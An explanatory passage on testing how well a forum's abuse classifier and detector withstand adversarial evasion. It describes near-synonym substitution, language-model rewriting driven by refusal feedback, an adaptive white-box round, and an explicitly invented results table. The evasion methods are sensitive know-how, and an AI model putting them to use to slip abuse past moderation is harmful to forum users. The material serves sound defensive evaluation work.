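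Suppose a forum uses a classifier to block abusive English comments. The forum's owner has added adversarial training on near-synonym substitutions and a detector that holds suspicious comments for a moderator, and wants to know how much these defences help.

The attacker wants to publish an abusive comment and sees only whether it appears. The forum suspends an account after ten blocked or held comments, so the query budget is ten. The attacker may change anything as long as readers still recognise the abuse and its target.

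The test uses two attacks, each with five of the ten submissions. The first replaces words with near-synonyms chosen using a substitute model, which is the kind of change the training covers. The second rewrites the comment with a language model, using each refusal as feedback.

The tester collects comments that people agree are abusive until there are 400 that both the old and the new system block. The tester separately counts comments that either system misses without any attack. With 400 comments, the 95% margin of error is at most about five percentage points. The tester also runs 2,000 harmless comments through both systems to measure false alarms.

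**Validity.** Three people judge every altered comment that gets past the defence, along with a mix of unaltered abusive and harmless comments. An attack succeeds only if at least two of them find the altered comment still abusive towards the same target.

In the adaptive round, the owner freezes the defence and gives a separate team the weights, the detector and its threshold. The team adapts both attacks using 200 other comments, then runs them once on the 400, still with ten submissions per comment. An altered comment succeeds only if it gets past both the classifier and the detector.

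Invented results might look like this:

| Test | Near-synonyms | Rewriting | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 140 (35%) | 160 (40%) | 212 (53%) |
| New system, same attacks | 28 (7%) | 88 (22%) | 100 (25%) |
| New system, adapted attacks | 72 (18%) | 132 (33%) | 160 (40%) |

The static test would suggest that the defence cut successful attacks by more than half. Against attackers who know about it, the reduction is only about a quarter. If the new system also holds 3% of harmless comments that the old one would have published, the owner could fairly write:

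"In our test, attackers who knew our defence and had ten submissions got 40% of abusive English comments past it (95% interval 35% to 45%), compared with 53% for the old system. The defence also holds an extra 3% of harmless comments for review."

The owner can't claim that the filter is robust to paraphrase in general, because a better rewriting attack might succeed more often. The test also left out misspellings, hidden characters, other languages and backdoors. If the owner retrains the classifier or changes the detector's threshold, they have to run the adaptive round again.
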